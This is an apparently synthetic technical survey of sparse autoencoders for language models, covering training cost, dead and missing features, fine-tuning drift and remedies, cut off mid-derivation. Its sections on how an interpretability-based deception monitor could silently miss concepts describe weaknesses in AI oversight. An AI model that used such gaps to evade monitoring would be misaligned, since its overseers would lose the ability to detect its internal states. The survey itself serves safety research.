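# Limits of sparse autoencoders: training cost, dead, missing and unreadable features, and validity after fine-tuning

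## What a sparse autoencoder does and what full coverage would require

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger model, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long learned list. Researchers hope that each entry on the list represents something people can recognise, such as French text, a famous bridge or a security flaw in code. Safety researchers would like to use such a list to monitor a model for internal signs of deception, for example, without relying on what the model writes. This use is more demanding than a demonstration because the list must include the concepts that matter, and its entries must be valid for the version of the model that people run.

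### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each compute new vectors for every token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Much SAE work uses activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

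*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream holds the combined output of about 100 neurons for each of its dimensions.

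### Superposition: more concepts than dimensions

Many neurons in a network respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network hard to interpret one neuron at a time. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A concept here is anything the model represents, whether or not anyone has found it.

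The explanation rests on two hypotheses, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, so an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the concepts present. The superposition hypothesis adds that these directions are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles to each other. A space of n dimensions can hold only n directions at exact right angles, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles.

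Concepts whose directions overlap interfere with each other, but sparsity, meaning that few concepts are present at once, keeps the interference low. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with three concepts in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. If one concept is present with strength t, the reading along its own direction is t and the reading along each of the other two is −t/2. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers all three strengths exactly. But if all three concepts are present with equal strength, their directions cancel, and the activation is the same as when none is present.

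Such collisions are less frequent when the concepts are rarer. In the survey's smaller example, two concepts share a single dimension, pointing in opposite directions. If each is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the other, both are present on one token in 10,000, and the reading fails only on those tokens. The readout must discard negative readings, because a purely linear one captures at most half the variance of either concept, however rare they are.

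In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks that arrange their concepts in this way, but cautioned that it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether models are in some deep sense made of such directions or whether the directions are a convenient description. An SAE is built on that description, so it has no natural entry for a concept that a model stores in another form.

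### Encoder, non-linearity, decoder and loss

An SAE's full list of directions is its dictionary, and one entry, with its direction and its rule for firing, is a feature. (Many papers say "latent" for a feature, to keep it apart from whatever the model itself represents.) The first half of the SAE, the encoder, takes an activation x of n numbers and computes a strength for each of M features, where M is much larger than n:

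f = σ(Ex + b)

The matrix E has one row per feature, and each row acts as a detector: its product with x is large when x points the same way as the row. The offsets b raise or lower each detector's reading, and the non-linear function σ sets most of the readings to zero. A feature fires on a token if its strength is above zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from the features that fired:

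x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … 

Each d is the direction of one feature, and c is a fixed starting point. Training adjusts all these numbers, over a very large collection of activations, to make a loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, S(f), grows with the number or strength of the features that fire. A larger λ allows more reconstruction error in exchange for fewer or weaker active features. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that without the sparsity term, the network could copy its input without disentangling anything. If λ is too large, the SAE loses information.

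Recovering M strengths from n numbers, with M larger than n, is possible only if most of the strengths are zero. Even then, finding the best sparse answer exactly is intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues chose the one-step encoder partly because it can handle billions of activations, and partly because they worried that a cleverer solver might recover things the model itself cannot use. As a result, the encoder can miss a feature on some tokens even when the dictionary contains exactly the right direction.

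A toy example with two dimensions and three features shows the steps. Feature 1, for French text, has direction (1, 0); feature 2, for legal language, has (0, 1); and feature 3, for fraud, has (0.6, 0.8). The offsets are zero, and the encoder's rows equal the feature directions. The activation is x = (1.3, 1.5).

The encoder's readings are 1.3 for French, 1.5 for legal language and 0.6 × 1.3 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.98 for fraud. All three are positive because the directions overlap. If all three passed through, the decoder would return about (2.49, 3.08), nearly double the input. If σ instead keeps only the largest, then f = (0, 0, 1.98), and the decoder returns 1.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.19, 1.58), with a squared error of about 0.02.

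The strengths (1.3, 1.5, 0), which represent "French legal text", rebuild x perfectly but use two features instead of one. With a penalty of λ for each feature that fires, the total loss is 2λ for this answer and 0.02 + λ for the fraud answer, so the fraud answer has the lower loss once λ exceeds about 0.02. Without the penalty, "French legal text" would have the lower loss.

### Four ways to enforce sparsity

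Designs differ mainly in σ and in the penalty.

- **ReLU with an L1 penalty** sets negative readings to zero and adds λ times the sum of all the strengths to the loss, which discourages firing but also shrinks the features that do fire.
- **TopK**, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, brought to large language models, keeps the k strongest features for each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty.
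- **BatchTopK**, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the n × k strongest readings across a batch of n tokens, so that a complicated token can use more than k features and a simple one fewer.
- **JumpReLU**, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each feature its own learned threshold, passes readings above it unchanged, and penalises the number of features that fire.

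In the toy case, if only fraud fires, the loss with an L1 penalty is lowest at a strength of 1.98 − λ/2, so any positive λ shrinks the strength below its best-fitting value. An SAE could also lower the L1 penalty without changing its reconstruction, by making strengths smaller and directions longer. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues fix every direction's length at one, and Templeton and colleagues multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction.

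Offsets cause a similar loss. A ReLU encoder could set French and legal language to zero with an offset of −1.5 on every reading, but this would also reduce fraud's reading from 1.98 to 0.48. A JumpReLU threshold of 1.6 sets the same two features to zero and leaves fraud at 1.98. But as Bussmann and colleagues point out, people training a JumpReLU autoencoder have to search for the λ that yields the sparsity they want, whereas with TopK and BatchTopK they choose k directly.

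### L0 and FVU, and what they leave out

Two numbers describe most SAEs. L0 is the average number of features that fire on a token. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the share of the variation in activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) gives the formula in full:

FVU = Σ‖xᵢ − x̂ᵢ‖² / Σ‖xᵢ − x̄‖²

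Here x̄ is the mean activation and the sums run over a sample of tokens. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that always returned the mean would score 1. Reconstructions worse than the mean score above 1. For a dictionary of fixed size and a given training method, lowering L0 usually raises FVU, so papers tend to report the two together.

Neither number measures coverage. FVU weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Suppose one direction carries 99% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly but loses half of the remaining variance. The FVU is then 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, which looks excellent. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) splits the score into a part for the strongest direction and a part for everything else. FVU also ignores how the errors affect the model's output. For that reason, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in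 *Gemma Scope*, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, rely first on a test that replaces the real activation with the reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text.

Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely large dictionary could hold a separate direction for every possible activation. It would reach perfect reconstruction with an L0 of 1, but nobody would learn anything from it.

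### Four ways a dictionary can fall short

Bricken and colleagues consider a decomposition useful if people can say when each feature fires and how it affects later layers, and if the features together account for a significant part of what the layer does. They list monitoring a network for a specific feature among the uses this would allow. A safety monitor needs close to full coverage of the concepts it is meant to catch. Each concept needs a feature that fires when, and only when, the concept is present, somebody has to know what that feature stands for, and all of this has to be true of the deployed model. If the monitor raises no alarm, the concept may be absent, or the dictionary may have failed in one of four ways.

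A feature is dead if it never fires on a large sample of tokens. Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both use a sample of 10 million tokens, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues count a feature as dead if it fires on fewer than one token in 10 million. Dead features use memory and computation but cover nothing, so a dictionary's usable size is its number of live features. These definitions can also mislabel working features for very rare events, which may be the events of interest in safety work. For example, a feature for something that occurs once in 50 million tokens has roughly an 82% chance of not firing in a sample of 10 million.

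A concept is missing if the model represents it but no feature corresponds to it. In the toy dictionary, if the fraud feature is removed, the French and legal-language features together reconstruct x = (1.3, 1.5) exactly. The reconstruction error falls to zero, and a monitor reports French legal text. A monitor built on features cannot report a concept that has no feature, and nothing in the SAE's own output shows that the concept is missing.

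Limited size is one reason for such gaps. Gao and colleagues expect that an SAE must be very large to recover all of a capable model's relevant concepts, and larger dictionaries take more compute to train. Shu and colleagues note that rare concepts are harder to capture than common ones. Some gaps would remain at any size. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two concepts always occur together in the training data, no method that learns from reconstruction alone can reliably separate them without further assumptions. If their strengths also keep a fixed ratio, one feature along their combined direction can reconstruct both in every example, and a second feature would only increase the sparsity penalty.

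Missing concepts are hard to count because nobody has a full list of what a model represents. Lieberum and colleagues warn that many of the features in their collection probably overlap, so the size of the dictionary is not a count of distinct concepts. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier on activations, for a concept they can name and label in advance. SAEs were attractive because they might also find concepts nobody had thought to name, but researchers have no list of those concepts to check the results against.

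A feature is unreadable if it fires and helps to rebuild the activation, but nobody can say what it fires on. It could be a blend of several concepts, a by-product of training, or something real that people have no ready description for. An auditor can neither set an alarm on such a feature nor dismiss it as harmless. Even a readable feature is limited evidence of how a model behaves. Templeton and colleagues, who found features related to lying and power-seeking in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, caution that a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

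Finally, the dictionary may be out of date. Developers train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it, for instance into a chat model that follows instructions, and often keep adjusting it afterward. These changes may move the model's directions, but a frozen dictionary, one trained on an earlier version and applied unchanged, keeps its old detectors. Suppose fine-tuning shifts fraud in the toy model from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.96, 0.28). A token with fraud at strength 2 now has the activation (1.92, 0.56). The old encoder outputs 1.92 for French and 1.6 for fraud. If σ keeps only the largest value, the monitor reports French text.

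Fine-tuning can also give a model a new concept, which a dictionary trained before fine-tuning could not have learned. Lieberum and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on base models and a smaller set on one instruction-tuned model for comparison. Anyone studying a Gemma 2 chat model with the base-model SAEs therefore has to check whether they still apply. This matters most in safety audits, since the behaviour an auditor is looking for may have entered the model during fine-tuning.

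## Training runs: compute, data and storage

The number of concepts a dictionary can cover depends first on how large a dictionary can be trained. Training an SAE takes compute, activations from the language model, and usually enough disk space to store them. At the sizes in use today, training one SAE takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train its language model. But researchers at Anthropic expect that finding every feature in a model would take more compute than training the model did.

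### Counting the operations

An SAE with M features, trained on activations of n numbers, has about 2nM weights, half in the encoder and half in the decoder. For each token, training performs six matrix products of size n × M. Each takes about 2nM operations, one multiplication and one addition per entry. Two of the products carry the activation forward through the encoder and the decoder. The other four work out how the error would change with the decoder's weights, the feature strengths, the encoder's weights and the encoder's input. Over T tokens this comes to:

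operations ≈ 12 × n × M × T

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights. The SAEs cover four positions in each of the model's 32 layers, and half of them have 131,072 features. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, so training one SAE of that size on a billion tokens takes 12 × 4,096 × 131,072 × 10⁹, or about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. At two bytes per number, the billion activations fill about 8 terabytes.

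Pretraining a language model takes about six operations per weight per token, by a common rule of thumb. An 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly 110,000 times as many as training the SAE.

The formula excludes the compute needed to produce the activations. Running Llama-3.1 8B up to its middle layer takes roughly 7 billion operations per token, so generating a billion activations takes about as much compute as training the SAE.

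A timing from Google supports the formula. Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 activations for a 131,072-feature SAE in 45 milliseconds on eight TPUv3 chips. If each activation had 3,584 numbers, as in the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B, the formula gives 2.3 × 10¹³ operations per batch. Doing that many in 45 milliseconds takes 52% of the chips' peak speed, close to the 50.8% that Lieberum and colleagues report.

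Sparsity can reduce the compute needed for training. When only a few dozen features fire on a token, most entries in four of the six products are zeros or multiply zeros. Gao and colleagues wrote code that skips them, and for the gradient with respect to the encoder's input, they sum over the whole batch before multiplying. Only the encoder's forward pass still involves every feature, because a TopK SAE has to compute all the readings before it can pick the largest. One dense product out of six remains, so compute falls at most sixfold, approaching 2nMT.

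### What the large runs used

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. They published neither the model's size nor a token count, so outsiders cannot apply the formula to these runs. They report that training compute scales with the number of features times the number of training steps, and that they chose the length of the largest run to minimize loss for a fixed amount of compute. Over the range they tested, the best results with more compute came from increasing both features and steps, with features growing somewhat faster. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, leaving about 12 million that fire.

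OpenAI's largest SAE had 16 million features. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations, splitting the dictionary 512 ways across processors. They estimate that a naive implementation could have been ten times slower at this scale. OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-4's activations. If each activation has about 10,000 numbers, which is a guess, dense training would have taken about 8 × 10²² operations, and their sparse implementation perhaps a sixth of that. Even with the sparse implementation, they did not have enough compute to keep training this SAE until its error stopped falling.

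They also fitted a curve to the lowest error reachable at each compute budget on GPT-4:

FVU ≈ 0.09 + 0.056 / C^0.084

Here C is the SAE's training compute as a share of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The exponent is small, so FVU falls slowly as compute grows. The curve gives an FVU of 0.21 at a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. If the curve held up to the full amount, FVU would still be about 0.15.

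Google's Gemma Scope used so much compute more because of the number of SAEs than the size of any one. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs, on every layer of two Gemma 2 models and selected layers of a third, using 4 to 16 billion tokens for each SAE. They released over 2,000, counting versions at different sparsity levels. The project used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute, or about 15% of Gemma 2 9B's according to Google DeepMind (2024). Both figures work out to a little over 6 × 10²² operations. By the formula, training a single 131,072-feature SAE on Gemma 2 9B's activations for 8 billion tokens takes 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a ten-thousandth of that model's pretraining compute.

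Storage was a larger burden than these ratios suggest. Lieberum and colleagues stored activations at four bytes per number, so 8 billion tokens from one position in one layer of Gemma 2 9B filled about 100 tebibytes (roughly 110 terabytes). The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes. They considered this good value because storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. It also let them retrain SAEs later at different sparsity levels. Reading the data then became a bottleneck, because training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B consumes more than a gibibyte per second.

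*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes an even larger successor, which covers five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features, and four selected layers in each model also have residual-stream SAEs with up to a million. Google DeepMind's release announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports totals of about 110 petabytes of stored data and more than a trillion trained weights. Neither document gives the total compute. A million-feature SAE on the largest model has about 11 billion weights, two-fifths as many as the model itself.

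Some of these dictionaries span several layers, because a model can spread one concept across layers and a single-layer SAE then captures only part of it. In a dictionary spanning L layers, each layer contributes its own features, and each feature needs a direction for many of the other layers, so the number of weights and the dense computation both grow with L². McDougall and colleagues used a version of OpenAI's sparse code to make the computation grow roughly in proportion to L, and started training from already trained single-layer SAEs. For ordinary JumpReLU SAEs, they found no benefit from the sparse code at their scale. The sixfold saving is therefore a maximum, and some training methods and hardware save much less.

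### Why a complete dictionary could cost more than the model

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, reported that training their SAEs took "orders of magnitude less compute" than training the models they studied. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues wrote that getting all the features in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They had no estimate of the total number of features, but thought it quite likely that they had found too few by orders of magnitude. They had 12 million live features, so a shortfall of two orders of magnitude would put the total at roughly a billion.

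A larger dictionary requires more compute per token and more training tokens. The concepts it adds tend to be rarer than those in a smaller dictionary, and training the SAE to represent a concept requires many examples of it. Suppose a concept's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the thousandth most common concept is a thousand times rarer than the most common one. The number of tokens needed to get a fixed number of examples of the rarest concept in the dictionary is then proportional to the number of features. Since training compute is proportional to features times tokens, it grows with the square of dictionary size.

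A billion features is about 7,600 times the 131,072 in the worked example. If the number of training tokens grows in proportion, training an SAE of that size on one layer takes 7.6 trillion tokens and about 4 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about 500 times the compute used to pretrain the 8-billion-weight model. The activations would fill about 60 petabytes, and the dictionary would have 8 trillion weights. Under the same assumptions, training an SAE on one layer takes as much compute as pretraining the model once the SAE has about 44 million features.

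These figures assume a starting ratio of about 7,600 tokens per feature, which comes from the example and is not a measured requirement. They also assume dense computation. Perfect use of sparsity would reduce the factor of 500 to roughly 90.

The largest uncertainty is how fast the token requirement grows. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for an SAE's error to stop falling grew as about M^0.65 on GPT-4 activations and M^0.6 on GPT-2 small. At the GPT-4 rate, the billion-feature SAE takes 23 times the pretraining compute with dense training, or about 4 times with perfect sparsity. Google also increased tokens less than proportionally, training Gemma Scope's million-feature SAEs on only four times as many tokens as those with 16,000 features.

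Gao and colleagues point out that their rule "must break at some point", because the number of tokens on which each feature fires would shrink toward zero. Judging by the average feature, that point could lie beyond a billion features. If 32 features fire per token, the average feature in the 131,072-feature example fires on about 240,000 tokens. With a billion features, and tokens growing more slowly than features, the average is still about 11,000. Rare features fire on fewer tokens than this, however, and they are the main reason for building such a large dictionary.

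Whether Anthropic's statement is right therefore depends mostly on the number of features per layer, which nobody knows. With a billion features in each of 32 layers, training the SAEs would take about 120 times the pretraining compute, even under the assumptions above that require the least compute (slow token growth and perfect sparsity). With ten million features per layer, it would take about 6% of the pretraining compute under the same assumptions. Today's SAEs take little compute to train because they have between thousands and tens of millions of features and usually cover only one layer.

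### Labelling millions of features

A trained dictionary is a list of numbered directions without names. Templeton and colleagues found that their SAEs had too many features to inspect them all. At one minute per feature, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need 100 years to inspect 12 million. Researchers therefore have a language model read texts on which a feature fires and write a description. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues did this for millions of features from several models and SAE designs.

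The price of labelling features depends on how much text the labelling model processes. Suppose it processes 5,000 tokens per feature, enough to cover some examples, a description and a test of that description on a few more texts. A million features would then take 5 billion tokens, which would cost $5,000 at one dollar per million tokens. A billion features would cost $5 million.

Labelling features can take more operations than training the autoencoder. A labelling model with 70 billion weights performs about 7 × 10¹⁴ operations to read 5,000 tokens for each feature. Training in the 131,072-feature example takes about 5 × 10¹³ operations per feature, a fourteenth as many. Labelling operations grow in proportion to the number of features, but training operations grow faster if the number of training tokens also increases in proportion to dictionary size. In that case, training takes more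 operations than labelling beyond roughly two million features.

Checking a label properly takes more compute than writing one. A description such as "the word stop" may fit every text on which a feature fires, even if the feature fires only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". To catch this, the labelling model also has to predict the feature's activations on texts where it does not fire, and it needs more of these texts when the feature is more specific. Gao and colleagues called this check "extremely expensive" when GPT-4 makes the predictions. They used a method that needs less compute and describes each feature by short patterns of tokens, but it only captures simple features.

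Templeton and colleagues argue that a dictionary is worth the resources needed to train it because it only has to be trained once. After that, finding the feature for a new concept typically takes one or a few well-chosen prompts, whereas probing may require a new labelled dataset for each concept. The argument is stronger the more concepts an auditor wants to look up, but it only applies to concepts the dictionary contains.

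### Replaying stored activations

The worked calculations assume that every training step uses new activations. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, tested whether an SAE can learn as much from a smaller stored set of activations, or buffer, that it sees many times. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, with an average of 32 features firing per token. They ran all 96 combinations of four dictionary sizes, three training lengths (128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats) and eight buffer sizes. The buffers ranged from the full number of training activations, each seen once, to 1/128 of that number, each seen 128 times.

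Koriagin and colleagues scored each SAE by its explained variance (1 − FVU) on a million tokens kept out of every buffer. Very small buffers lowered the score: when trained on 128 million activations in total, a 16,000-feature SAE reached 0.580 if it saw one million activations 128 times, against 0.639 if all were new. Scores rose quickly with buffer size and then levelled off. The researchers counted a buffer as sufficient if its score was within 0.005 of the best for the same dictionary and training length.

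| Features | Best explained variance, 128M activations | 640M | 1.28B | Smallest sufficient buffer at 1.28B | Storage saving at 1.28B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.639 | 0.652 | 0.653 | 20M | 64× |
| 32k | 0.661 | 0.680 | 0.681 | 40M | 32× |
| 64k | 0.665 | 0.700 | 0.703 | 80M | 16× |
| 128k | 0.673 | 0.711 | 0.720 | 160M | 8× |

At the longest training length, the smallest dictionary needs 153 GiB of activations instead of 9.5 TiB. The levelling-off also appeared in two other layers, in three sizes of the Qwen3 model, and with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. It appeared with other kinds of text too, though a 32,000-feature SAE needed twice as many distinct activations for mathematical text (80 million) as for Python code (40 million).

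The savings depend on the tolerance. With a stricter tolerance of 0.0025 and 640 million activations in total, the largest dictionary's saving fell from 8 times to 4 times. Koriagin and colleagues ran each configuration once, so they did not measure how much explained variance differs between repeated runs, which matters for tolerances this small.

To describe the pattern, they convert a buffer of U activations, repeated R times after the first pass, into an effective number of activations N:

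N = U × [1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

The constant R\* sets how many repeats are useful. While R is well below R\*, a repeat is worth nearly as much as a new activation. When R is far above it, N stops growing at U × (1 + R\*). The fitted R\* is about 24 for the smallest dictionary and about 8 for the largest, so larger dictionaries get less out of repetition. Explained variance (EV) then follows:

EV = 0.760 − 0.328 / D^0.486 − 0.440 / N^0.477

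D is in thousands of features and N is in millions of activations. The second term is the loss from limited dictionary size, and the third is the loss from limited data. The formula fits the measured scores well. For the 16,000-feature SAE trained for 128 passes over a million activations, N is about 25 million, and the predicted and measured scores are both 0.580. With unlimited features and data, the formula predicts an explained variance of 0.760.

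The 0.760 ceiling applies to SAEs with 32 features firing per token, not to all SAEs. In the same study, a JumpReLU SAE with only 32,000 features but about 100 firing per token reconstructed slightly more of the model's activity (0.763).

Replay reduces computation by a smaller factor than it reduces storage. It avoids running the language model again, but the SAE still takes the same number of training steps. Koriagin and colleagues give a formula for total computation but did not measure running time. At an estimated 7 billion operations per Llama activation, the formula gives a reduction of about 8.5-fold for the 16,000-feature SAE with 64 passes. The reduction is only about 1.8-fold for the 131,072-feature SAE with eight passes, because training the larger SAE accounts for most of the computation. With a billion features, the saving would be negligible.

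In the longest runs, the smallest sufficient buffer doubled each time the dictionary doubled, staying at about 1,200 distinct activations per feature. If that continued far beyond the tested sizes, a billion features would need around 10 petabytes of storage for one layer. An SAE also cannot learn a concept from replay if the concept is absent from the buffer.

### Reusing smaller dictionaries and splitting large ones

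Starting from an SAE already trained on a smaller model can also save compute. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned two linear maps (each with an added offset) between the residual streams of a small and a larger model from the same family. One map takes the larger model's activations into the small model's space, and the other takes them back. Placing the small model's SAE between the two gives a new SAE for the larger model. Because the maps are linear, they can be multiplied into the SAE's weights, so they add no separate step when the SAE runs.

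Without further training, the transferred SAE reconstructs clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because its features can only use as many dimensions as the small model has. When Chen and colleagues moved an SAE from Pythia-70m, with 512 dimensions, to Pythia-160m, with 768, its features could not use a third of the larger model's dimensions. With further training, the transferred SAE reached around 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% fewer operations than an SAE trained from random weights, counting the operations needed to learn the maps.

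The estimate holds only if the activations are already on disk and the small model's SAE exists. For small dictionaries, learning the maps takes more compute than it saves. The models are also tiny by current standards, and explained variance does not measure whether the dictionary has learned concepts that only the larger model represents.

If training cost grows with the square of dictionary size, halving the cost allows only 1.4 times as many features for the same money, and a sixfold saving from sparse code allows about 2.4 times as many. Closing a hundredfold gap in the number of features would take a ten-thousandfold saving.

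Both Gao and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues suggest a mixture of experts, which could reduce compute by more than a fixed factor. The SAE's features would be divided into groups, and a small router would send each token to one group. The encoder would compute readings only for that group, avoiding most of the one dense product that sparse code still requires. With 64 groups, the sparse estimate for a billion features falls from about 6 × 10²⁵ operations to about 10²⁴, slightly more than pretraining the 8-billion-weight model. Neither team trained such an SAE in these papers.

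The design may cover fewer concepts. A feature cannot fire if the router sends the token to the wrong group, and a concept that turns up in many kinds of text may need a copy in every group, leaving less space for other concepts. The design also does not reduce the number of training tokens. Templeton and colleagues therefore also suggest looking for ways to learn rare features from less data, perhaps by using gradients from the language model, which measure how much each part of an activation affects the output.

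## Why features die, and which remedies work

Dead features limit how many concepts a training budget can cover, and their share varies widely. In the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, about 2% of features were dead at 1 million features, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. Between the second and third SAEs, the dictionary grew eightfold, but the number of live features grew only about fourfold, from 2.7 million to 12 million.

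Gao and colleagues reported that only 7% of the features in OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4 were dead. That leaves about 15 million live features, more than in the Anthropic SAE twice its size. The two teams used different language models and SAE designs, so the comparison does not show why a smaller share of OpenAI's features died.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the SAE settings the same and changed the model. Almost no features died on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Rates also ranged from 20% to 80% between layers of a single protein model, ESM3. The cause therefore had to lie at least partly in the activations. (Simon and colleagues count a feature as dead if it never fires on 100,000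 held-out examples, a far smaller sample than the 10 million tokens used at Anthropic and OpenAI, so their percentages are not directly comparable with those above.)

### Why a dead feature stays dead

Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the loss. Suppose a feature's reading is −3 on some token, so ReLU sets its strength to 0. A small change to the feature's encoder row might move the reading to −2.99, but the strength would still be 0 and the loss would be the same, so the encoder row's gradient is zero. The gradient for the decoder direction is proportional to the strength, so it is zero too. If this happens on every token, training never changes the encoder row or the decoder direction.

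In a TopK SAE, a feature can also die despite having positive readings, because it gets no gradient if it never ranks among the k largest on any token. Unless the training method adds another gradient, the feature can only become active again if other parts of the SAE change.

### Resampling, ghost gradients and AuxK

Bricken and colleagues used resampling. At intervals during training, they gave dead features new weights that pointed toward activations the SAE was reconstructing badly. This did not scale well. Anthropic's January 2024 *Circuits Updates* reported that very large SAEs could easily have more than 50% dead features even with resampling.

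The same update introduced ghost gradients, which add a term to the loss in four steps:

1. Run the SAE normally and record the error, meaning the part of the activation it failed to reconstruct.
2. Run it again using only the features that have not fired for 2 million tokens, with an exponential function in place of ReLU. The exponential is positive and has a non-zero gradient even when the reading is negative.
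3. Scale the combined output of these features to half the length of the error.
4. Add the squared distance between this output and the error to the loss, rescaled to match the ordinary reconstruction loss.

One remedy is to push dead features during training toward whatever the live ones fail to reconstruct. Anthropic found that this left very few dead features, often none, but roughly doubled the compute. They considered the extra compute worthwhile for very large SAEs, where resampling left more than half of the features dead.

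*Browse these SAE Features on Neuronpedia*, a practitioner's account of training SAEs on GPT-2 small, describes a similar benefit. A 50,000-feature SAE with three rounds of resampling took 20 hours to train on a billion tokens. After a switch to ghost gradients and some other changes, a 25,000-feature SAE reached similar reconstruction quality in 3 hours on 300 million tokens. Training time fell in proportion to the number of features multiplied by the number of tokens, so the saving came from the smaller dictionary and less text.

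The case for ghost gradients soon weakened. Anthropic later disclosed on its Transformer Circuits Thread that a bug had marked every feature as dead at the start of training. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse, so part of the benefit had come from applying ghost gradients to features that were not dead. The March *Circuits Updates* reported that, after other changes and bug fixes, several earlier measures no longer helped meaningfully.

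By April, Anthropic had dropped both resampling and ghost gradients because under 1% of features were dead without them, according to the April *Circuits Updates*. The new setup raised the sparsity penalty gradually from zero over the first 5% of training, started the encoder as a copy of the decoder and let decoder directions have any length. The team had not tested every change separately, so it is unclear which ones kept features alive. The low rate did not last at larger sizes. A month later, Templeton and colleagues used this setup to train the SAEs in which 35% and 65% of features were dead.

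Gao and colleagues instead used an auxiliary loss called AuxK. It uses the dead features with the largest readings to reconstruct the error left by the live features, and adds a small multiple of the error in that reconstruction to the main loss. They also started the encoder as a copy of the decoder. They found that up to 90% of features died without such measures.

All of these methods are based on the assumption that features die during training. But Simon and colleagues found that in the worst cases, most features were dead before the first training step. They had started with a similar assumption, expecting unusual activations to disrupt training gradually.

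### How an offset kills features before training

In some layers, a few of the numbers in every activation are large and nearly constant. Suppose one of them is about 1,000 on every token, while the activation's other numbers vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A weight of 0.01 on the large number in a feature's encoder row adds 10 to the feature's reading on every token, and a weight of −0.01 subtracts 10. The other numbers together typically move the reading by only about 1, so the sign of one small weight determines whether the feature always fires or never does.

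To generalise this, Simon and colleagues split the activation x into its mean μ and its deviation from the mean. With all offsets starting at zero, a feature with encoder row w has the reading:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The term w·μ is a constant shift, the same for every input. The term w·(x − μ) is the signal, which depends on the input. What matters is how large shifts are compared with signals, and one ratio measures this:

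γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

Here σ lists the standard deviation of each of the activation's n numbers. The share of dead features then follows in four steps.

1. Each encoder row starts as a random direction of length one. Across features, the shifts therefore follow an approximately normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖μ‖/√n.
2. For a given feature, the signals are also roughly normal across inputs, with standard deviation ‖σ‖/√n.
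3. Among N inputs, the largest signal is about C standard deviations above zero, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. For N = 100,000, C is 4.26.
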